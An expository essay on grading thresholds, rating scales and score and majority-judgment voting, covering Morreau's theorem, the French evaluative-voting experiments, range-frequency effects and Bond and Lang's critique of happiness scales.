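A grading threshold is the level of merit at which a person moves from one grade to the next. Suppose two panels of three members grade proposals X and Y, and the members' private opinions of the proposals' merit, on a scale from 0 to 100, are the same in both panels. Everyone on the first panel has a threshold of 60 for "good". On the second panel, the threshold is 65 for member 1, 50 for member 2 and 70 for member 3. Everyone on both panels says "fair" from 40 up to their own threshold for "good".

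| | Opinion of X | Opinion of Y | First panel: X | First panel: Y | Second panel: X | Second panel: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 70 | 62 | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Member 2 | 55 | 66 | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Member 3 | 58 | 64 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| **Median** | 58 | 64 | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |

The first panel chooses Y and the second chooses X. Y is better by both the median and the average of the private opinions (the averages are 64 and 61), so the second panel's choice misrepresents its members' opinions. Averaging the grades wouldn't help, because with 2 points for "good" and 1 for "fair", X still wins in the second panel, 5 points to 4. Each member of that panel graded each proposal without comparing it with the other. A grade can therefore be absolute in one person's usage without having a shared meaning, and a group needs grades that are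 both absolute and shared.

The philosopher Michael Morreau generalized cases like this into a theorem in *Grading in Groups* (2016). He supposes that each grader has a private opinion of every item's merit, more fine-grained than the grades, and uses thresholds to convert it into a grade. A grading rule then turns everyone's grades into a ranking. If we could see the private opinions, we could combine them directly by some other method, such as averaging. Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its ranking of any two items must agree with the direct method's for every set of private opinions that could lie behind the grades, given what we know about the thresholds.

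His theorem covers the case in which we know nothing about the thresholds, so that each grader might have any thresholds at all, whatever the others have. It assumes finitely many items, and a scale of merit with no top or bottom and no gaps. No grading rule is then sound if the following conditions all hold:

- The rule always produces a complete ranking, and it can handle every combination of rankings that the graders' grades might imply for some three or more items.
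- If everyone gives one item a higher grade than another, the rule ranks it higher.
- No grader is a dictator over those three or more items.
- The direct method orders two items by looking only at the graders' opinions of those two, as averaging does.

The first condition requires a scale with at least three grades, so the theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, where voters have only two grades and can't use them to rank three candidates.

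The proof shows how uncertainty about thresholds destroys information. Suppose a grader's private opinions of three items are 80, 60 and 30. With one set of thresholds she reports "excellent", "good" and "poor", and with another she reports "good", "acceptable" and "reject". Someone who knows nothing about her thresholds learns only the order of the items from either report, because any two reports that imply the same order are compatible with the same private opinions.

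If a grading rule is sound, its verdict must agree with the direct method for all the private opinions that fit the grades. Which opinions fit depends only on the order of each grader's grades, so the verdict also depends only on that order. The rule therefore amounts to a way of combining rankings.

Arrow's independence condition then follows. Suppose each grader orders X and Y the same way in two sets of rankings. We can choose thresholds so that each grader's private opinion gives X the same merit in both cases, and likewise for Y. The direct method's ordering of X and Y depends only on these opinions, so it must be the same in both cases. The method inherits Arrow's other conditions from the grading rule, so his theorem shows that no such rule exists.

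Ratings escape Arrow's theorem because a rule can use the grades given to A and B, not just their order. If voters' thresholds are unknown, a rule can't use that extra information. Balinski and Laraki's own theorem about private relabellings leads to a similar conclusion. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether voters' thresholds are close enough for grades to have a shared meaning, and hardly at all about the mathematics.

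An unsound rule can still reach the right verdict. A rule is sound only if it is guaranteed to be right in every possible case, and we usually know more about thresholds than the theorem assumes. Morreau's more worrying point is that nobody can detect the problem by studying the rule. We can discover that majority voting produces cycles by working through its arithmetic, but the second panel's grades show no sign of the problem.

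If graders share thresholds, majority judgment has a limited guarantee. With an odd number of graders, the median grade is the grade that corresponds to the median opinion, so an option with a higher median grade also has a higher median opinion. It may still have a lower average opinion. Suppose three graders privately give X 61, 61 and 0 and Y 59, 59 and 100, and they all say "good" from 60 upwards. X has the higher median grade, but Y has a far higher average. Morreau's example of a sound rule does track averages, but his grades cover bands of equal width, so the example depends on equal steps as well as shared thresholds.

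### Training and written standards

Morreau compares his theorem with Sen's result about cardinal utilities, but he sees an important difference in that organisations regularly influence how people use words, while we may have no way to make utilities comparable. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council describes each of its six grades in writing. A grade 4 proposal, for example, is "very good" and shows "high international standards" of scholarship. Reviewers of medical evidence who use the GRADE system follow a protocol. Other panels practise on sample cases and meet to compare their marks.

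Written definitions only partly fix what a grade means, because phrases such as "very good" and "high standards" are as open to interpretation as the grade itself. Organisations can sometimes state thresholds in numbers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for phrases such as "likely", but Morreau (2019) notes in *Supergrading* that even this does not reliably remove the differences between readers. Balinski and Laraki's assumption is still reasonable for a small panel with practice cases and regular discussion, and their best examples (wine, diving, skating) involve such panels.

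Shared meanings are harder to establish in an election than on a panel. Balinski and Laraki expect campaigns, debates and media coverage to teach the public what the grades mean. Morreau doubts this because all of these use the same vague language as the ballot, and he thinks training voters like a panel is out of the question. Officials also couldn't correct for harsh and lenient voters afterwards, because changing someone's "excellent" to a "good" would be ballot tampering.

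### When different standards help

The other reply is that a group may not need shared thresholds. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, argue that soundness is too strict a requirement, because a panel can do well overall even if differing thresholds occasionally mislead it. They tested this with simulated panels that had to find the 10 most probable of 100 events. Each member received an estimate of every event's probability, with a random error of typically about 10 percentage points, and converted it into a grade. The panel then ranked the events by median grade, breaking ties at random.

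Lyon and Morreau compared three arrangements. In the first, all members shared thresholds spaced evenly over the scale. In the second, the computer drew separate random thresholds for each member. In the third, it drew one random set for all members to share. The first two arrangements did about equally well with most numbers of grades, and the third was clearly the worst. With only two or three grades, separate random thresholds did better than shared even ones. Beyond about five grades, adding more made little difference.

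Morreau later explained the advantage with a herd of oxen. Suppose you call an ox heavy if it weighs at least 1,000 kilograms, and I call it heavy if it weighs at least 500. If we both say "heavy", it weighs at least 1,000 kilograms. If only I say so, it weighs between 500 and 1,000, and if neither of us does, it weighs less than 500. Together we can sort the oxen into three classes, although each of us uses only two words. If we had agreed on a threshold, we could sort them into only two. The simulated panels with two grades and even thresholds had this problem, because they could not distinguish among events more probable than 50%, and the events they were looking for were all near the top.

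The common advice to standardise a panel's vocabulary can therefore backfire if the panel settles on a poor standard, but the evidence doesn't support avoiding a good one. When Lyon and Morreau replaced their invented probabilities with figures derived from a real forecasting experiment, evenly spaced shared thresholds did at least as well as random ones. They note that they tested only simulated groups of unbiased, equally skilled members. The oxen example also works because each ox has a real weight and, as Morreau specifies, each grader is accurate by their own standard. When two voters disagree about a candidate, there may be no true figure between their thresholds.

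Large numbers may still help in an election, because harsh and lenient voters could cancel each other out, as Morreau himself suggests. Whether they do depends on how the harsh voters are distributed among the candidates' supporters. Suppose 60% of voters privately give A 70 and B 50, and the other 40% do the reverse. If everyone says "good" from 60 and "fair" below that, A's median is "good", B's is "fair", and A wins. If half of each camp is strict and says "good" only from 75, both medians are "fair", but 30% of voters call A good and only 20% call B good, so A still wins on the tie-break. If instead all of A's supporters are strict and none of B's are, nobody calls A good, 40% call B good, and B wins, however large the electorate. We cannot tell from the Orsay ballots which of these cases applied there, because a strict voter who admires a candidate and a lenient voter who merely tolerates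 them may both tick "fair".

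## How ratings shift with the scale and the other options

To help separate voters' opinions of a candidate from what they mean by a grade, an experiment can change something about the ballot that shouldn't affect those opinions and check whether the grades change. French researchers have mostly changed the scale, either by renaming its grades (so that 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1) or by adding more. This tests whether a grade keeps its meaning from one scale to another. A direct test of whether an option's rating depends on the other options would have to keep the scale the same and change the options.

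### A minus sign on the ballot

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at five polling stations during the first round of the French presidential election on 22 April 2012. Researchers invited 4,319 voters to vote a second time on experimental ballots, and 2,340 agreed. Everyone filled in an approval ballot and also rated the same ten candidates on a longer scale, which depended on the town. The scale was 0, 1 and 2 in Saint-Étienne; −1, 0 and 1 in Louvigny, near Caen; and the whole numbers from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

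In theory the choice of scale shouldn't matter much, because adding 1 to every grade or multiplying every grade by ten cannot change the winner under score voting. Baujard and colleagues therefore tested whether voters contradict themselves equally often on every scale, and whether scales work alike when they have the same length but different labels, or different lengths.

A voter contradicts herself if she approves of one candidate and not another, but gives the second the higher grade. This happened on 3.8% of the pairs of ballots in Saint-Étienne, 3.4% in Louvigny and 8.9% in Strasbourg. The first hypothesis failed because the rates were not equal, but all three were low. Strasbourg's scale had 21 grades, which gave voters many more chances to contradict their approval ballots, and the contradictions there were mostly mild. The order of the candidates was therefore consistent across the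 two scales on nearly all ballots. This is evidence only of ordinal information, since a voter could pass this test while using the numbers quite differently on the two ballots.

The results fit the second hypothesis less well. Baujard and colleagues added 1 to each grade from Louvigny to make the grades comparable with those from Saint-Étienne. The average grade was then 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. The size of the rise also varied widely across candidates, as the table shows for seven of the ten.

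| | Average on 0, 1, 2 (place) | Average on −1, 0, 1, plus 1 (place) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande (Socialist) | 0.94 (1) | 1.14 (1) | +21% |
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 0.91 (2) | 1.11 (2) | +21% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative president) | 0.85 (3) | 0.90 (4) | +6% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 0.78 (4) | 1.06 (3) | +35% |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 0.67 (5) | 0.66 (8) | −2.5% |
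| Eva Joly (Green) | 0.46 (6) | 0.83 (5) | +80% |
| Jacques Cheminade (little known) | 0.12 (10) | 0.51 (10) | +321% |

Hollande won on both scales, but Le Pen dropped from fifth place to eighth.

Part of this is due to how the organisers counted blanks. They treated a blank as 0, which was the lowest grade on one scale but the middle grade on the scale used in Louvigny, so candidates whom many voters left blank automatically gained there. The effect can be large. Sarkozy's average in Louvigny, before adding 1, was −0.10, so a candidate whom every voter left blank would have beaten him with a score of 0.

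Blanks can't explain all of the difference between the scales, because a blank never counts as the top grade. Joly received the top grade from 8% of voters in Saint-Étienne and from 20% in Louvigny. Baujard and colleagues also looked at only the candidates each voter had approved, since voters presumably don't leave those blank. In Louvigny, 73% of voters gave every candidate they approved the top grade, 1. In Saint-Étienne, 53% gave at least one approved candidate the middle grade, which was also 1. Many voters seem to have felt that supporting someone requires a positive number, and the scale from −1 to 1 has only one positive grade.

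Voters also avoided negative numbers, as respondents had in a 1991 opinion survey by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. When people rate their own success in life, a negative number suggests failure, while a 0 at the bottom of the scale may only mean that they haven't succeeded. Similarly, a negative rating for a candidate suggests rejection, while a 0 may only mean that the voter has nothing to say in the candidate's favour. In Saint-Étienne a 0 could mean either, but voters in Louvigny could reserve −1 for candidates they rejected. They used it freely for Le Pen and Sarkozy, who had devoted supporters and many determined opponents.

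Changing the value of the top grade afterwards can't correct for this, because the voters had sorted the candidates differently. Baujard and colleagues calculated that the top grade in Louvigny would have to count for at least 7.5 points, instead of 1, for Le Pen to get back above the smaller candidates. But Bayrou would then fall from second place to fourth, so the two rankings still wouldn't match.

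The comparison is weakened because different towns used different scales. The researchers adjusted for politics by weighting each ballot according to the participant's official vote, so that every town matched the national result. A Le Pen voter's ballot counted 3.62 times in Louvigny and 1.23 times in Saint-Étienne. The weighting corrects for how many people in each town voted for Hollande, but not for the possibility that Hollande's voters in Louvigny liked Joly more than his voters in Saint-Étienne did.

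### The same test with random ballots

The 2017 experiment removed both problems. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes this second vote, held at four polling stations, two in Strasbourg and two in Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy, with eleven candidates. Voters at the same polling station received different scales at random. A blank now counted as the lowest grade, even when that was −1, and the ballots stated this rule. Voters seem to have understood it, because many never ticked the lowest grade and left a blank for candidates they rejected.

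In Strasbourg, 1,016 people took part, with 236 to 282 using each of four scales. The table shows the average ratings for eight candidates, again with 1 added where the scale starts at −1.

| | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Benoît Hamon (Socialist) | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Emmanuel Macron (centrist) | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
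| François Fillon (conservative) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan (minor) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| François Asselineau (minor) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Jacques Cheminade (minor) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

With three grades, labelling the lowest grade −1 raised the scores of all six minor candidates by a statistically significant amount, and with four grades it did so for five of the six. It made no significant difference to Le Pen's or Fillon's scores at the 5% level. Voters who didn't approve of Le Pen gave her the lowest grade whatever its label, but they were reluctant to give −1 to a candidate they had barely heard of.

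In the 2012 result, then, the negative grade disadvantages polarising candidates, as some of its advocates intend, but mainly by helping the others. The candidates who gain most are those voters know little about, which is harder to defend.

The result for Le Pen, however, mainly shows how people who reject a candidate respond to a minus sign. It is much weaker evidence about a candidate with many supporters. Delemazure (2025), in *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis*, reports that only 3% of the Strasbourg participants had voted for her, against 21% of voters nationally. Her average was so close to the bottom of every scale that it could hardly fall.

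The leader also changed in the three-grade comparison. Mélenchon led on the scale from 0 to 2, and Hamon led on the scale from −1 to 1. Chance may explain this, since about 250 people used each ballot and Hamon's lead was only 0.07. Mélenchon led on both four-grade scales. Baujard and colleagues draw no conclusion about who would have won, because the participants weren't representative of France.

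### More grades

The third hypothesis from 2012 concerned the number of grades. Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 grades of Strasbourg's 0 to 20 scale into three bands, 0 to 6, 7 to 13 and 14 to 20, to compare them with Saint-Étienne's scale of 0 to 2. The merged results were very close to those from Saint-Étienne.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Étienne (0, 1, 2) | 60.7% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
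| Strasbourg (0 to 20, merged) | 59.7% | 23.3% | 17.0% |

They could not reject the hypothesis that the two scales are equivalent, either for these totals or for the grades that voters gave to approved candidates. The distributions for individual candidates differed at the 5% level only for Sarkozy and Joly, and none differed at the 1% level. They tentatively suggested that score voting is robust to the choice of scale as long as no grade is negative.

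However, failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. Saint-Étienne had only 387 participants, and the analysis left out everyone who didn't say how they had officially voted. Some remaining differences were not small. Joly's share of top grades was 8% in Saint-Étienne and 18% in Strasbourg, and she overtook Le Pen, while Mélenchon overtook Sarkozy. As in the comparison of labels, the two towns could also have differed for reasons unrelated to the scale.

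About two-thirds of all the grades in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, so voters mostly used only five points of the long scale. French schools mark out of 20, and 10 is often the pass mark, so these voters had learned at school what the numbers mean. Baujard and colleagues use this to explain Sarkozy's grades, since voters who were disappointed with a president they still supported could give him a mark just above 10, which fell into the middle band.

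In Hérouville, where 661 people took part in 2017, voters were randomly given a scale from 0 to 3 or one from 0 to 5. If voters convert their opinions to grades in proportion, the lower half of each scale should receive the same share of the grades. The shares were nearly the same, at 78% on the shorter scale and 77% on the longer one. On the approval ballots, 77% of the marks were non-approvals. Almost every candidate had the same share of low grades on all three ballots.

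The averages were slightly less stable. Baujard and colleagues divided each average by the highest grade, so that 1 is the maximum. The candidates with the least media coverage had higher averages on longer scales. Asselineau rose from 0.05 on the approval ballot to 0.06 with four grades and 0.09 with six, and Cheminade from 0.05 to 0.06 and 0.08. Mélenchon, who came first on all three ballots, fell from 0.54 to 0.53 and 0.49. These changes were too small to change the winner, but Mélenchon's lead over Hamon with six grades was only about 0.01.

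The averages stayed stable because two larger changes roughly cancelled out. Of the voters who approved of Macron, 44% gave him an intermediate grade on the scale from 0 to 3, and 73% did so on the scale from 0 to 5, which lowered his score. Voters also gave more intermediate grades to candidates they didn't approve of, which raised scores. Among voters who didn't approve of Asselineau, the share who gave him an intermediate grade rose from 11% to 20%. These changes may not cancel out in another election. Longer scales should tend to narrow the gap between popular and obscure candidates, because a popular candidate has more approving voters who might lower their grades, and an obscure one has more non-approving voters who might raise theirs.

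Fewer voters also gave any candidate the top grade when the scale was longer. With four grades, 84% of voters used the whole scale, but with six grades only 65% did. Since nearly everybody gave somebody the lowest grade, the other 35% must have thought no candidate deserved a 5, the top grade.

This can happen even if nobody's standards changed. Suppose a voter thinks her favourite is 85% of the way from the worst imaginable president to the best. On the scale from 0 to 3 that is 2.55, which she rounds up to 3, the top grade. On the scale from 0 to 5 it is 4.25, which she rounds down to 4. Her opinion and standard are the same on both ballots, but her favourite gets only four-fifths of the available points on the longer scale.

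Baujard and colleagues regard it as a defect that someone who gives her favourite 4 and everyone else 0 has less influence than someone who gives her favourite 5 and everyone else 0. Longer scales make such differences more common. Sylvain Spinelli, the president of an association that promotes score voting, describes voters who use only part of the scale as "abstaining just a bit" and thinks they should be free to do so. But he concedes that this may leave voters unequally represented, and that some may hold back only because they confuse voting with marking schoolwork. A lukewarm voter ought to have less influence if ratings are supposed to record strength of preference, but if every voter is supposed to count equally, a shorter scale is safer.

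Few voters seem to have exaggerated. Only 11.7% of ballots that offered four grades, and 4.5% of those that offered six, used only the highest and lowest grades. But the ballots in the experiment did not decide who was elected, and Baujard and colleagues expect more tactical voting if a country adopted the method and parties began to advise their supporters.

### Whether words hold steadier than numbers

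Defenders of majority judgment claim a fixed meaning only for verbal grades, so they could attribute these shifts to the use of numbers. Delemazure, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Do Grades Have Absolute Meaning?*, an online study in which 1,955 participants graded French presidential candidates under majority judgment, using scales with different numbers of verbal grades. Candidates' grade distributions depended strongly on the scale. In the 2026 revision, the researchers conclude that what people mean by a grade depends on how many grades are available, and that grades therefore lack an absolute meaning.

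Adding a grade to a scale can change how often voters use the other grades without changing what those grades mean. Suppose the scale offers only "good", "acceptable" and "reject", and we add "very good" at the top. Some people who would have said "good" will now say "very good", so the share of "good" falls even if every word keeps its meaning. But the share who say "good" or better should stay the same. If it falls too, some voters have moved a candidate from "good" to "acceptable" merely because a better grade is available, and the threshold between those two grades has shifted. Only this second kind of change counts against fixed meanings. Majority judgment is sensitive to it, because when a candidate's median is near the boundary between two grades, a few per cent of voters crossing that boundary can change the median.

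The study varied the scale but not the election, so it doesn't show whether a candidate's grade would stay the same if another candidate joined or left the race. Answering that would require a different theory and a different experiment.

### When the other options change

Psychologists use the term contrast effect for the tendency to judge something as worse next to better things, and as better next to worse ones. Stretching ratings to fill the scale is one way to produce it. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a more general account in the 1960s, known as the range-frequency model. It combines an item's place in the range, meaning how far it lies between the lowest and the highest item, with its place in the order, meaning the share of the other items that it beats:

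judgement = w × place in the range + (1 − w) × place in the order

Both places run from 0 to 1, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose someone judges items of size 0, 5 and 10, with w = 0.5. The 5 is halfway along the range and larger than one of the two other items, so both places are 0.5, and so is the judgement. If a 20 replaces the 10, the 5 is a quarter of the way along the range but still larger than one of the other two items, so the judgement falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375.

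The model combines rating and ranking, which are usually treated separately. When w = 1, the judgements depend only on the range, so they are ratings stretched to fill the scale. When w = 0, they depend only on the order, and adding them up gives the same result as the Borda count. A voter with w between 0 and 1 is partly rating and partly ranking, even on a ballot that asks only for ratings. If there are only two options and the voter prefers one, w makes no difference, because the preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0 on both range and order.

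When w is below 1, adding an option can change the ratings of the others even if no voter considers it the best or worst. Suppose the model with w = 0.5 describes how 100 voters turn their private opinions into ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Of these voters, 45 value A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, while the other 55 value B at 10, A at 8 and C at 0. Then D enters the race. The 45 voters value D at 9, between A and B, and the 55 value it at 4, between A and C.

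| | A (no D) | B (no D) | A (D stands) | B (D stands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 55 voters | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 | 10 |
| **Average** | 8.08 | 8.43 | 8.53 | 8.05 |

B wins under score voting when D is not running, but adding D makes A the winner, even though D comes third. The first group now ranks B third of four instead of second of three, while the second group still ranks A second. If voters had only stretched their ratings, B would have won by 9.1 to 8.9 with or without D, because D is nobody's best or worst option. Advising voters to keep the ends of the scale fixed would therefore not be enough to prevent the change of winner.

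Such dependence may not always be harmful. Maskin argued for the Borda count on the grounds that the options people place between A and B are evidence about the gap between A and B. A simulation by Delemazure fits this view. It gave 30 voters random utilities for 2 to 15 candidates, and as the number of candidates rose, the Borda winner's total utility came closer to the highest total of any candidate. Losing candidates were useful there because the simulated voters submitted only rankings. On a rating ballot, D may instead distort the gap that a voter states.

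Voters can resist the effect of the range if they compare candidates with a standard that isn't on the ballot. Baujard and colleagues suggest that a sincere voter may imagine an ideal candidate and a terrible one, and place the real candidates in proportion between them. In Parducci's example, someone who keeps 0 and 20 in mind as the ends of the range will put a 5 a quarter of the way along it, whether the highest item present is 10 or 20. If she also ignores the order, her ratings satisfy independence.

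The grades given by voters in Hérouville offer some support for this. If the voters had compared only the candidates on the ballot, each would have given a favourite the top grade, whatever their w, because the best option always scores 1 on both parts of the formula. But with six grades available, 35% gave no candidate the top grade, so they must have had a standard in mind that none of the candidates met. That standard may move, because what someone can imagine in a president probably depends on the presidents and candidates they have seen. People who rate many things over a long period may likewise become harder to impress as those things improve, which matters when they are rating answers from an AI system in training.

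The 2012 and 2017 experiments can't settle how far ratings depend on the other options, because every ballot listed all the official candidates. A new experiment could test this by using random allocation, as in 2017, and leaving one minor candidate off half the ballots. Researchers could keep the scale and instructions the same and compare the ratings of the other candidates. Invented candidates or unfamiliar proposals would work best, since voters who have followed a campaign for months will remember the missing candidate anyway.

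### Agreement within one scale

A supporter of majority judgment can reasonably reply to the experiments on scales that an election uses only one scale. "Good" can mean something different on a ballot with five grades than on a ballot with seven, as long as all the voters with the same ballot mean the same thing by it. The diving judges who agree about 8.5 would need to relearn their marks if the sport switched to a 100-point scale, but that wouldn't show that they had never understood one another.

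The reply is sound. Voters can share a common language within one scale even if the thresholds move between scales. But accepting this means giving up the claim that grades are absolute in any broad sense. We could no longer compare one candidate's "good" with another's from an earlier election that used a different ballot. Le Pen's move from fifth place to eighth also suggests that ballot designers have some power over the result, even if all voters understand the ballot in the same way.

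The experiments also contain some evidence about voters who shared a scale. In Saint-Étienne, where everyone used 0, 1 and 2, just over half gave the middle grade to a candidate they approved of, and the rest set their threshold for approval elsewhere on the scale. In Hérouville, two-thirds of those with the longer scale gave at least one candidate a 5. As in Orsay, though, we can't tell from the ballots whether these voters disagreed about what the grades meant or about the candidates. In Saint-Étienne, they may also have had different standards for approving of a candidate.

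A shared scale also does not make a candidate's rating independent of the other candidates. Voters could all understand the grades in the same way and still assign them by comparing the candidates. They might then all lower a candidate from "good" to "acceptable" when a better one entered the race.

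## Whether the steps between ratings are equal

Voters could agree perfectly about what each grade means and still have no good reason to add the grades. Adding them treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. That equality is doubtful even for a single person, who may go from 4 to 5 for a small improvement but reserve 9 for something far better than an 8.

We don't know the rule by which a person turns an inner evaluation into a point on the scale. Oswald (2008) named this rule the reporting function in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*. If h is the evaluation and R the rating, then R = r(h). The steps between ratings are equal if r is a straight line, that is, if R = a + bh with b > 0.

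A person's happiness might rise by the same amount with every extra £10,000 of income, but she might be reluctant to give ratings near the top of a questionnaire scale. As her happiness goes from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, she reports 3, 5, 6.5 and 7.5. Her answers wrongly suggest that extra money matters less to her the more she has. The economist Oswald criticised the common claim that surveys had proved that this is true of people in general. The surveys had shown that reported happiness flattens out as income rises, but this could be due to happiness itself, the reporting function r, or both. Claims about direction need only the much weaker assumption that r always increases, so that a person who gives a higher rating is happier.

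### Three things called cardinal

A straight-line relationship requires evaluations to have sizes as well as an order. People who call evaluations "cardinal" can mean at least three different things.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from choices among gambles. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and A is assigned a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The utility of B is then the chance p at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with chance p and C otherwise. If her choices are consistent in certain ways, these utilities carry cardinal information, since only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

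Another method is to ask her to compare differences directly, for example whether moving from C to B would be a bigger improvement than moving from B to A. If she can answer enough of these questions consistently, her answers also determine numbers up to a choice of zero and unit. Some economists would measure the differences by what she is willing to pay, but that depends partly on how much money she has. Finally, she can rate the options on a scale. Those ratings look cardinal because numerals are evenly spaced.

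These three can disagree without anyone making a mistake. She might be indifferent at p = 0.8, judge the two improvements equal, and rate the options 10, 6 and 0. B would then lie 80% of the way from C to A by her gambles, 50% by her comparisons and 60% by her ratings. The first figure is high because she hates to risk getting C. The third may be high because she learned at school that 5 is a poor mark. Her gambles would match her comparisons only if she had no special attitude to risk, and her ratings would match her comparisons only if her reporting function were straight. Being able to assign these numbers doesn't guarantee either condition.

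Score voting records strength of preference only if differences in preference can be meaningfully compared and the ratings reflect those differences. Proving that people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities establishes neither condition. The word "utility" has added to the confusion. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that economists came to use the word for preferences instead of happiness, and effectively gave up on measuring feelings until interest revived in the 1970s.

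### When the order of two averages is safe

In the three-voter table, A's ratings are 9, 5 and 5, and B's are 4, 6 and 6. Relabelling every 6 as an 8 makes B win, but no relabelling could make C win.

The order of two average ratings stays the same under every increasing relabelling only if one set of ratings is at least as high as the other at every quantile, that is, at every position when each set is sorted from lowest to highest. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A dominates C because it is higher at every position. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has higher top and bottom ratings but a lower middle one.

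This is the right condition because a rating of 6 can be treated as six steps up from 0. An option's total is then the sum, over all steps, of the step's size times the number of voters whose ratings include that step.

| Step | Voters who climb it for A | Voters who climb it for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step from 0 to 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
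| Each step from 6 to 9 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal steps, A leads B by 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 points. But B leads on the step from 5 to 6, so B wins if that step is large enough compared with the others. A is level with or ahead of C on every step, so no choice of step sizes could put C ahead of A.

### Bond and Lang's argument

Researchers on happiness have relied on averages of ratings for decades, and they have argued about equal steps more than anyone else. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the usual surveys cannot tell us which of two groups is happier on average. A longer draft, Bond and Lang (2016), makes the premises explicit:

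- Happiness varies continuously. However happy people are, they could always be slightly more or less so.
- Each answer covers a range. People say "very happy" when their happiness passes some threshold, and those who say it are not all equally happy.
- The answers reveal only an order. Either happiness has no amounts at all, or it has them on a scale that nobody knows. In both cases, any increasing relabelling of happiness itself fits the answers equally well.
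- The order of two averages is therefore settled only if one group is at least as happy as the other at every quantile.
- A few broad categories cannot establish this without an assumption about how happiness is distributed inside them.
- Researchers usually assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, for each group. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross somewhere, and in large samples the estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal.

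So there is always some relabelling that reverses the result. Bond and Lang don't believe that everyone uses the same reporting function, but they grant it for the sake of argument, and their conclusion still holds.

Bond and Lang's empirical appendix (2018) re-examines nine well-known findings. One comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave vouchers to randomly chosen families in public housing so they could move to areas with little poverty. The table compares families who moved with their counterparts in the control group.

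| | Control group | Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |

The movers look happier, and their average is higher for any increasing numbers we assign to the three answers. Bond and Lang instead relabel the happiness that underlies the answers. They put the threshold for "pretty happy" at 0 and the one for "very happy" at 1, and fit a bell curve to each group. The movers have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.63, while the control group has a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.79. Because the control group is more spread out, its happiest sixth or so is happier than the happiest sixth of the movers.

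A relabelling that stretches the top of the scale makes those people count for more. Bond and Lang replace each level of happiness x with e^(cx), where a larger c means a stronger stretch. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so the spread matters more as c grows. The two groups have equal averages when c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²), which is 1.33 before rounding. Beyond that, the control group is happier on average. Bond and Lang suggest that a few families might have been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods and lost something by leaving.

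To reverse other findings, they stretch the bottom of the scale instead. They judge how extreme each stretch is by comparing the resulting distribution of happiness with the US distributions of income and wealth, which are skewed by a few very rich people.

| Finding | Stretch that reverses it | Resulting lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Top, c = 0.32 | Less than US incomes |
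| Movers are happier than the control group | Top, c = 1.33 | Less than US incomes |
| Americans became less happy as national income grew | Bottom, c = 0.68 | Less than US incomes |
| Married people with children at home are less happy than those without | Bottom, c = 0.74 (men), 0.64 (women) | Similar to US wealth |
| Disabled people are less happy | Top, c = 1.41 | Far more than US wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom, c = 2.69 | Far more than US wealth |
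| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | Bottom, c = 4.7 | More than US wealth |

Rankings of countries change even more. Nigeria is the happiest of 59 countries if the top of the scale is stretched strongly, and the least happy if the bottom is stretched equally strongly.

The mathematics is correct, and it shows that the data alone cannot rank average happiness. The published abstract also claims that "plausible transformations" reverse the standard results in all nine areas. That claim fits the first rows of the table better than the last ones. Bond and Lang find it easy to believe that disabled people would be less happy on average under a broad range of scales. Some relabelling nearly always reverses a result, so once we judge some relabellings more plausible than others, showing that a reversal exists is not enough. *A Happy Probability* (2024) similarly calls the choice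 between "ordinal" and "cardinal" too narrow, and proposes asking how close to cardinal the ratings are.

The Moving to Opportunity case also depends on differences in happiness among people who all answer "very happy", which more categories would reduce. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asked people about life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale, and the two versions gave almost identical regression results. Differences within categories therefore mattered little, at least in that survey. The spacing between categories, which is what matters for adding up votes, remains an open problem.

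### Ratings and later actions

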